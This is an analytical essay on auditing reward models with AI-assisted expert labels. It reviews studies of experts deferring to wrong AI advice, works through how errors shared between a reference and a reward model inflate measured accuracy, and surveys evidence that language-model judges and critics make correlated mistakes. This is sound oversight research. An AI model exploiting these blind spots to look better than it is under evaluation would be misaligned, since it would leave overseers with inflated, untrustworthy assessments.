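Jain's participants spent only a few minutes on each sentence. One of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers far more time. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were correct 75% of the time.

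Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a group that received $15 for nearly every question they got right. The researchers suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. If a mistaken legal argument correctly describes three real cases, a reader who looks them up will trust the conclusion more, even though none of them relates to the mistake.

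Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

Ten more people answered the questions without any AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's scores towards its own accuracy of 75%. An auditor who shows excellent experts the model's verdict may therefore lose the benefit of their judgement.

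In the other study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 in conversation. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. People who rejected a wrong answer had often noticed the model contradicting itself, which wouldn't work with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

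Bowman and colleagues had found the opposite in their sandwiching trial, where people working with a model scored higher than both the model alone and themselves unaided. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on the specialised exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that careful questioning produced the gains.

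A simpler explanation is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and the model gets 65% right on any set of them. Following this rule, the pair would score 79 without the person judging any of the model's arguments. Once a newer model also gets those 40 questions right, the person adds nothing. The rule can't explain the gains on the reading comprehension test, where participants may have contributed a different skill. But it suggests that sandwiching results from older models are a poor guide to whether people can supervise newer ones.

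### What happens when the reviewers are experts

Most people in these experiments were not specialists, but Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) recruited four experts in international policy for *The LLM Effect*. The experts labelled interviews about AI policy in India, choosing topics for each paragraph from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions on screen.

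The experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. These figures are Cohen's kappa, where zero means no more agreement than chance would produce and 100% means complete agreement. Agreement rose on all four transcripts, and on one of them it went from 36.6% to 84.4%. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

Of the topics GPT-4 assigned, 44.0% matched the labels of experts working alone, and 71.4% matched the labels of experts who had seen its suggestions, though GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. No independent answer key existed, so some of the extra agreement may reflect real corrections. Even so, an audit that uses AI-assisted labels as its standard risks overstating the model's accuracy.

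Choi and colleagues also found signs that experts overlook what the assistant leaves out. At an earlier stage, the experts drew up the list of topics, and two of them first saw a list by GPT-4. These two mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and rarely added their own. GPT-4 had missed five of the 20 topics that all four experts eventually agreed on, including policing and surveillance. The two experts who hadn't seen its list had considered those five important.

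Medical trials can measure the harm more directly because their cases have known answers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. It may have been larger for physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's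 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial had no group working without AI, so the difference between its groups combines the damage from bad advice, which is over-reliance, with the benefit of good advice that some physicians didn't get, which is not. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with a similar problem. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists working alone would be very unlikely to do as badly as 19.8%, so over-reliance must account for much of the fall. But an assistant wrong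 on 30% of cases is unusually bad, and in ordinary use the radiologists might have learned to distrust it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer and the medical passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer.

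Whether physicians kept their correct answer seems to have depended heavily on the citations. Physicians who saw no support for the model's wrong answer in the cited passages kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a passage supported the wrong answer kept their correct one in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the more convincing wrong answers may have come with the more convincing passages.

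This doesn't necessarily contradict Jain's finding that quotations do no harm, because Jain's participants saw quotations without a verdict, while Chanda's saw them offered in support of an answer already on the screen. A passage about the right disease and drug can easily seem to prove an answer when it doesn't.

Some studies report much lower rates of over-reliance, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to drop a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. The 560 include the cases in which the AI was right, where over-reliance was impossible. Counted the same way, the 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned in Chanda's study would be 2% of all 736 decisions, but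 they are 35% of the 48 in which a physician answered correctly and then received wrong advice. The 35% figure is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether experts can catch an assistant's mistakes.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong advice from an AI. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI system that diagnoses skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which suggests that practice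 protects people more than knowledge alone. But even the physicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

The physicians in that study may have resisted the wrong advice because they knew the subject well. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model gave physicians a misleading answer about rare blood diseases, which few physicians see often, they mostly did no better than on their first attempt and sometimes did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Developers turn to AI-assisted experts for the questions that experts find hardest, so an audit is more like diagnosing one of these diseases than diagnosing something the physician sees every week.

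### When an expert with AI does better than the AI alone

An assisted expert who sometimes follows bad advice could still be the best judge available. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As *Confirmation bias* summarises it, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but do better when creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

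Labelling is a decision task, and the AI is increasingly better at it than people. Jain's approach worked because it found the sentences on which people still did better than the AI and gave them only those. Without that selection, assisted people did better than unassisted people but never outperformed the AI.

Trials with physicians show similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians consulted the AI either before or after forming their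 own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Models can quickly become good enough that experts no longer improve their answers. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions, physicians tried to improve answers written by models. They succeeded with answers from September 2024 models, but not with those from April 2025 models. These physicians might still have been good judges, because writing a better answer is harder than recognising one. But the result is a bad sign for a method that relies on experts to notice what a model got wrong.

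When the model is more accurate than the expert, an assisted expert's labels can be less accurate than the model's and less independent than blind labels. The form of assistance therefore matters, because some forms leave more of the judgement to the expert than others.

### Which displays preserve the expert's own judgement

It is safest for experts to record a label before they see any advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites this as a way to reduce over-reliance, and it fits the finding that physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. It doesn't fully prevent the problem, because Chanda's physicians all answered alone first and still gave up correct answers. But the first label is kept, so an auditor can see every change made after the advice and have another expert examine it.

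After the first label, showing the expert evidence without a conclusion best preserves their judgement. This means quotations with links to their sources for factual claims, and it could be an input that the expert can run for code. For the file-opening function, a critic could give the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" and let the expert see whether the file opens, without stating that the function is unsafe. The expert then relies on what the program does rather than on the critic's opinion. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, as it is here.

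Evidence of this kind is not available for every question. When an assistant can offer only an argument, arguing both sides seems better than arguing one. In *Confirmation bias*, people who read both cases were right more often when the model was wrong, though Jain's participants got no benefit from a similar display. Reasoning followed by a verdict is the riskiest display for a reference standard, and adding a confidence figure doesn't make it safer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that assistants should show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. That might help, but the expert would then depend on the assistant for this judgement too.

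Better displays take reviewers more time. Every form of assistance in Jain's experiments slowed people down, and search results on their own slowed them most. By contrast, the policy experts in Choi's study more than doubled their speed when GPT-4 suggested the labels. If assisted experts finish in half the usual time, an auditor should find out whether the assistant saved them some searching or made the judgments for them.

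If the critic has no comments, changing how comments are presented cannot help. Experts should therefore finish their own search for problems before learning whether the critic raised any objection.

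## How shared errors distort a reward model's measured accuracy

When an expert mislabels an item, whether because of bad AI advice or an unrelated slip, the reward model loses credit if it judged the item correctly and gains undeserved credit if it made the same mistake. Its measured accuracy therefore depends on which items the expert gets wrong as well as how many.

### How two error rates combine into one score

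Suppose that each item is a pair of responses and that one of them really is better. Let p be the share of items the reward model gets wrong, q the share the reference gets wrong, and J the share both get wrong. With only two possible labels, two judges who are both wrong must have picked the same response, so they agree. At least one of them is wrong on p + q − J of the items, which leaves 1 − p − q + J on which both are right. Adding the items on which both are wrong gives the measured accuracy:

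$$A = 1 - p - q + 2J$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive this formula for any two classifiers that choose between two answers.

If the two judges' errors are unrelated, J is simply pq: a reward model that is wrong on 20% of all items is also wrong on 20% of those the reference gets wrong. Otherwise J also depends on the error correlation r, which is zero for unrelated errors and positive when the mistakes tend to fall on the same items:

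$$J = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Take a reward model that is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs. The table shows its measured accuracy against different invented references:

| Reference | Error correlation | Pairs both get wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone expert, wrong on 200 | 0 | 40 | 68% |
| Assisted expert, wrong on 100 | 0 | 20 | 74% |
| Assisted expert, wrong on 100 | 0.25 | 50 | 80% |
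| Assisted expert, wrong on 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 86% |
| Assisted expert, wrong on 100 | 0.67 | 100 | 90% |

The last row is the limit, because the two judges can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives the same figures for an 80% accurate classifier and a 90% accurate reference. The classifier scores 74% if the errors are independent and 90% if it repeats all the reference's mistakes.

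The audit scores the reward model correctly where the reference is right and backwards where it is wrong, so measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy, 1 − p, by 2J − q. Measured accuracy is therefore too high exactly when J is more than half of q, which means that the reward model is wrong on more than half of the items the reference gets wrong. In the example, the assisted expert mislabels 100 pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, the audit wrongly marks the reward model correct on 80 of these pairs and incorrect on the other 20, which raises its score from 800 to 860.

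Since J lies between zero and q, the same expression limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to at most q in either direction. If measured accuracy is 86% and the reference is wrong on 10% of items, true accuracy is between 76% and 96%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases in a similar way for diagnostic models scored against labels written by a language model. The best case assumes that the diagnostic model and the labels agree as often as their error rates allow, and the worst case assumes that they disagree as often as possible.

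### Difficult items and misleading items

Some error correlation is almost unavoidable, because some items are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that half of the 1,000 pairs are easy, and neither the reward model nor the reference ever gets them wrong. On the hard half, the reward model is wrong 40% of the time and the reference 20% of the time, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. They will both be wrong on 40 pairs, twice as many as we would expect from their overall error rates, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.17. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a similar problem with the true labels. Two judges' errors can be unrelated within the sound answers and within the flawed ones, and still be correlated over the whole set.

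Shared difficulty brings measured accuracy closer to true accuracy but can't push it higher. In this example measured accuracy is 78%, still below the true 80%. Measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy only if the reward model is wrong on more than half of the reference's mistakes. For that to happen, the model must do worse than a coin toss on some kinds of item, which means something is misleading it. This can happen on the hard pairs in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, where length and formatting favour the wrong answer. If length and formatting also mislead the expert, or the critic whose advice the expert follows, the audit will count many of the reward model's mistakes as correct.

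By contrast, the audit usually understates the accuracy of a very accurate reward model. If the model makes fewer than half as many errors as the reference, it can't be wrong on half of the reference's mistakes, so the audit never overstates its accuracy. A perfect reward model would score only 90% against the assisted expert in the table.

### Why more accurate labels can be riskier

In the table, the lone expert makes twice as many mistakes as the assisted expert. If the lone expert's errors are independent of the reward model's and the assisted expert's have a correlation of 0.5 with them, the lone expert's labels understate the reward model's accuracy by 12 points and the assisted expert's overstate it by six. The assisted expert's labels give the closer estimate, but overstating accuracy can lead a developer to accept a reward model that isn't good enough. For example, a developer who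 requires at least 83% accuracy before training on a reward model would correctly reject the 80% model using the lone expert's labels, although those labels would also lead the developer to reject some models that are good enough. Using the assisted expert's labels, the developer would accept the 80% model and train another model on scores that are wrong more often than the requirement allows.

Auditors can also correct the lone expert's figure more easily. If the errors are independent and the auditor knows the reference's error rate, the agreement formula can be solved for p:

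$$p = \frac{1 - q - A}{1 - 2q}$$

For the lone expert, the correction gives an error rate of (0.8 − 0.68)/0.6, or 20%, which is right. For the assisted expert, it gives (0.9 − 0.86)/0.8, or 5%, so a measured accuracy of 86% is corrected to 95% when the true accuracy is 80%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations of several established correction methods, all of which performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were related.

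An auditor can't tell from the measured accuracy alone whether a reward model shares the reference's errors. A score of 86% could come from an 80% accurate reward model that shares most of those errors, or from a 95% accurate one that is independent of the reference. Rechecking the disagreements doesn't show which is the case because shared errors are among the agreements, as *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) recognises.

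Platanios and colleagues explain why adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Two judges give one agreement rate but leave three unknowns, p, q and J. Three judges with independent errors give three agreement rates and three unknown error rates. If all three do better than chance, that is enough to solve for each judge's accuracy without trusted labels. If their errors may be related, there are four equations with seven unknowns, and infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution with the most independent errors. This brought their estimates within a few percentage points of the truth on two datasets, but it would assume away much of the problem in an audit where shared errors are the main worry.

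An unassisted expert's errors are not always independent of the reward model's either, since tired raters and reward models can both prefer longer answers. If the expert and the reward model are each wrong on 20% of items, a correlation above 0.375 between their errors makes the reward model's measured accuracy too high. Assistance could even lower the correlation if it helps the expert see through the misleading features that also affect the reward model.

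### How the worse reward model can win

Many audits exist to choose between reward models, so the order matters more than the exact scores. If every candidate's errors are independent of the reference's, the order survives. The formula then becomes

$$A = (1-q) - p\,(1-2q)$$

and a lower error rate always gives a higher score. With a reference that is wrong on 10% of items, reward models with true accuracies of 85% and 80% score 78% and 74%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the better model still wins.

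If the worse model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's, while the better model's remain independent, the worse model scores 86% and the better one 78%. The better model's five-point lead in true accuracy becomes an eight-point deficit in measured accuracy. Labelling more pairs in the same way would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong choice.

This could easily happen if one candidate shares its base model with the critic and the other doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. Experts who rely on such a model's advice could carry part of this bias into their labels, and a company that audits with its own critic would then tend to favor its own reward models.

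The effect can build up over several rounds of development. A reward model can score 100% only by reproducing every reference label, including the wrong ones. A developer who keeps the highest scorer from each generation will therefore favour models that share the assisted expert's mistakes, even if nobody trains on the audit labels.

Foody considers an extreme case in which a classifier is right half the time, no better than chance, and the reference is wrong on 30% of cases. If the classifier repeats all of the reference's errors, the agreement formula gives it a measured accuracy of 80%. Foody reports the result as a Matthews correlation coefficient, where zero means no skill and one means perfect classification, and the classifier scored up to 0.65.

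### What happened when people labelled with a model's suggestions

The examples so far assume a correlation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows experimentally how much a model's score can change when people label with its suggestions on the screen. The 410 participants were crowdworkers. In the main part of the experiment, they read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama, an open model from a different developer.

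The researchers then scored each model's labels against the people's. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, trust and relationships in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

The content of the labels also changed. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. To anyone studying vaccine decisions, data would have seemed much more important to these speakers with the assisted labels than with the unassisted ones.

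GPT-4's suggestions made annotators agree more, and auditors often treat such agreement as a sign of good labels. All five annotators chose only 8% of the themes GPT-4 had assigned when working without suggestions, but 38% when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. Each annotator worked separately, but they all saw the same suggestions, so their agreement was partly agreement with GPT-4.

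Other common checks would not have revealed the problem. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and failed basic comprehension questions about as often as unassisted annotators. They also spent longer on each excerpt, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54, though some of the extra time went on rating GPT-4's suggestions.

These results probably overstate the effect in a careful audit of factual labels, because the task was subjective, the annotators were not specialists, and each model was graded on labels made with its own suggestions. Without an independent answer key, there is also no way to tell how much of the rise came from people noticing themes they would otherwise have missed. But expertise alone may not solve the problem, since the policy experts studied by Choi and colleagues also moved strongly towards GPT-4's labels.

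Using another company's model as the assistant may not remove the distortion either. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the labels of people who worked alone. If people move towards GPT-4's labels, Llama's score will probably rise too, even though they have never seen Llama's suggestions.

### Incorporation bias, and errors shared without contact

The most direct form of this problem is incorporation bias, in which the result being tested helps determine the reference standard and so inflates the measured accuracy. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study of how well scans detect faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate on the shunt, which they made after looking at the scans. If they operated because of a misleading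 scan, the study would count that scan as correct.

A related problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when the people who make the reference diagnosis know the test result. They may search harder for evidence of a disease after a positive test. Likewise, an expert who knows that the reward model gave one of two answers a low score might check that answer more carefully for flaws than the other.

Auditors can prevent both by hiding the reward model's output from the expert. But two judges can share errors even when neither knows what the other decided. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) constructs a numerical example of this. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. The reference is a blood culture, which detects half of the cases and never gives a false alarm. A new test detects 160 of the 200 cases, so its true detection rate is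 80%.

If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test detects 80 of the 100 cases that the culture finds, and its measured detection rate is correct. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients who have typhoid, the new test detects 96 of those 100 cases and only 64 of the 100 that the culture misses. Its measured detection rate is 96%, because the calculation leaves out most of the cases it misses. The results might be correlated if both tests look for related traces of the infection and fail when the traces are faint.

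The new test's overall accuracy, by contrast, looks lower than it is. It is 88%, given the 10% false-alarm rate that Storey and colleagues assume, but about 85% when measured against the culture. This follows from the rule above, since the new test is wrong on only 36 of the 100 patients the culture gets wrong. A reward model can therefore appear to catch a much larger share of dangerous answers than it does, while its overall accuracy looks slightly worse than it is. Auditors who report only one of these figures could easily miss the distortion.

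Two distortions can also cancel out. Storey and colleagues tried a second reference test that is right for 85% of patients with typhoid and 85% of those without it. Against this reference, the new test's measured detection rate was 51% with independent errors, 67% with a correlation of 0.4 and 79% with a correlation of 0.7. The last figure is close to the true rate because the shared errors happened to offset the reference's false alarms. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues show that the direction of the distortion can also depend on how common the condition is. If a test and its reference both have detection rates of 80% and false-alarm rates of 20%, and their errors are moderately correlated, the measured detection rate is too low when the condition is rare and too high when it is common. An audit may therefore be accurate on one set of outputs and misleading on another, even with the same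 reward model and experts.

Shared false alarms can distort a reward model's measured precision even more. In one of Foody's examples, 100 cases in 1,000 are positive, which here would mean that 100 answers are flawed. The classifier flags 260 cases, of which 80 are positive, so its precision is 31%. If the reference repeats 90 of the classifier's 180 false alarms, the measured precision is 65%. A critic could cause this by persuading the expert to accept the same baseless objections that the reward model raises.

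### When both judges see the same evidence

The dental review by Alkhattab and Bokhary includes a rare case in which researchers tested the same family of commercial software against two kinds of reference. In one study, an expert and a trainee read the same 20 X-rays as the software, which detected 92.3% of the disease they identified. In the other, two specialists examined three-dimensional scans without knowing the software's results. The software detected 47.9% of the teeth they judged affected, while clinicians detected 65.3%. The studies also differed in their patients, size and methods, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

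Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish shared errors from incorporation bias. They found no sign in the studies they reviewed that the software's output had influenced the human readings. The software and the readers made the same errors because both relied on the same image, and neither could detect disease that the image did not show. Hiding the software's output from the readers would not have prevented these errors. The reference has to come from information the software did not have.

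They also work out what a good score would mean if the software did no more than imitate human readers. Suppose that a person reading an X-ray finds 27% of the disease, and that software trained to imitate such readings agrees with 90% of the positive ones and flags 2% of the negative ones. If the software has learned nothing about the disease beyond what the readings contain, its true detection rate is

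$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26$$

so a reported 90% would correspond to an actual 26%. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario and not as a correction to apply to published figures. Real software might pick up signs that readers overlook and do better, or share more of their blind spots and do worse, and its agreement with the readers can't show which.

When a reward model and an expert both judge the file-opening function by reading its code, they rely on the same evidence, like the software and the dentist looking at one X-ray. Both may accept the prefix test because it looks reasonable, even if the expert has never seen a critic's comment or the reward model's score. Running the function on a suspicious path gives the expert evidence that the reward model didn't have. A critic that suggests such a path can therefore make the expert's label more independent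 of the reward model, even if the critic and the reward model come from the same developer. A critic that only rates the function as safe adds no evidence, and if it shares a base model with the reward model, it may well be wrong about the same functions.

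## How often language models make the same mistakes

A critic's mistake can raise a reward model's score only if the reward model makes the same mistake and the expert accepts it. Researchers have studied the first condition by comparing the errors of hundreds of language models. Almost all of these studies leave people out, so evidence on the second condition has to come from separate experiments.

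### Why a critic and a reward model fail together

The most obvious reason models make the same mistakes is a common origin. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further, and they may make the critic from the same one, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. If the original model never learned that a text prefix is a poor test of whether a file is inside a folder, both models made from it will probably accept that test unless later training corrects them. Outsiders may not know that two models share an origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

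Even unrelated models learn from much of the same public text, so they can all learn a misconception that is common online. Their later training is similar too. If raters at two companies both prefer confident, well-formatted answers, both companies' models will learn to prefer them, and so may the critics and reward models built on those models.

Some items are also hard for any judge. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as we would expect if some inputs are difficult whatever the design.

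### Better models, more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a measure for multiple-choice questions that adjusts for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

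Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. c_exp is the same probability for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these and whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. A result of zero means that the models agree only as often as their accuracies imply.

Suppose two models each pick the better response in 80% of pairs, with complete confidence. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. With two options and equal accuracies, this similarity equals the correlation between their errors.

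Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

In one experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the judge's score. Part of this correlation is expected, since accurate judges resemble other accurate models, which deserve higher scores. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation remained for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller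 Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Random picking is a low baseline, because exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong option that would attract people too.

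On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added an estimated 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models matched, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 5 points. On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, the same rise in accuracy added about 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. An auditor who uses a leading model from a different developer than the reward model's may therefore gain little independence.

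These match rates don't apply directly to comparisons of two responses, because two judges who are both wrong always pick the same response. For these comparisons, the auditor needs to know how often both judges are wrong.

### Nine judges with the information of two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

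A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the average of their errors varies as much as the average from n independent judges would, where

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

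Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. In about half of the mistakes that all nine judges made, they called something a contradiction when most people did not, and the models may use the word more broadly. But Kohli found nearly the same result on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, where the answers are more definite. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which makes nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The majority was right on 92.7% of these pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. On the sentence task, asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

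By the same formula, panels of people provided an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on sentence tasks like this one. The estimate is rough because each item's labels were drawn at random from the pool, so they don't necessarily come from the same people across items.

Newer models are more accurate, but they seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three models were right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models were right on 66% of the same pairs, with an error correlation of 0.20.

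Mislabelled pairs could account for much of the 0.56. When a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to err together. Suppose several judges err independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels are wrong. Each judge's measured accuracy is then about 92%, and their errors appear correlated at 0.33 even though they share mistakes only by chance. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would have little effect on it. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models supplied the labels for several of its categories.

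The causes remain uncertain. Kohli attributes only about 7–14% of the sentence panel's shortfall to item difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain why leading models make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its data could not distinguish shared training from other possible causes, namely overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

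### Choosing a critic from another model family

An obvious precaution is to use a critic from a different model family than the reward model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps. They had 15 models with publicly downloadable weights, from five families, judge true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. False agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim.

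With one type of probe, error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. False agreement differed little, at 9.8% of the false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42 within them), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

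Part of the explanation is that two families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without these two models, false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and stayed at 8.4% with the second.

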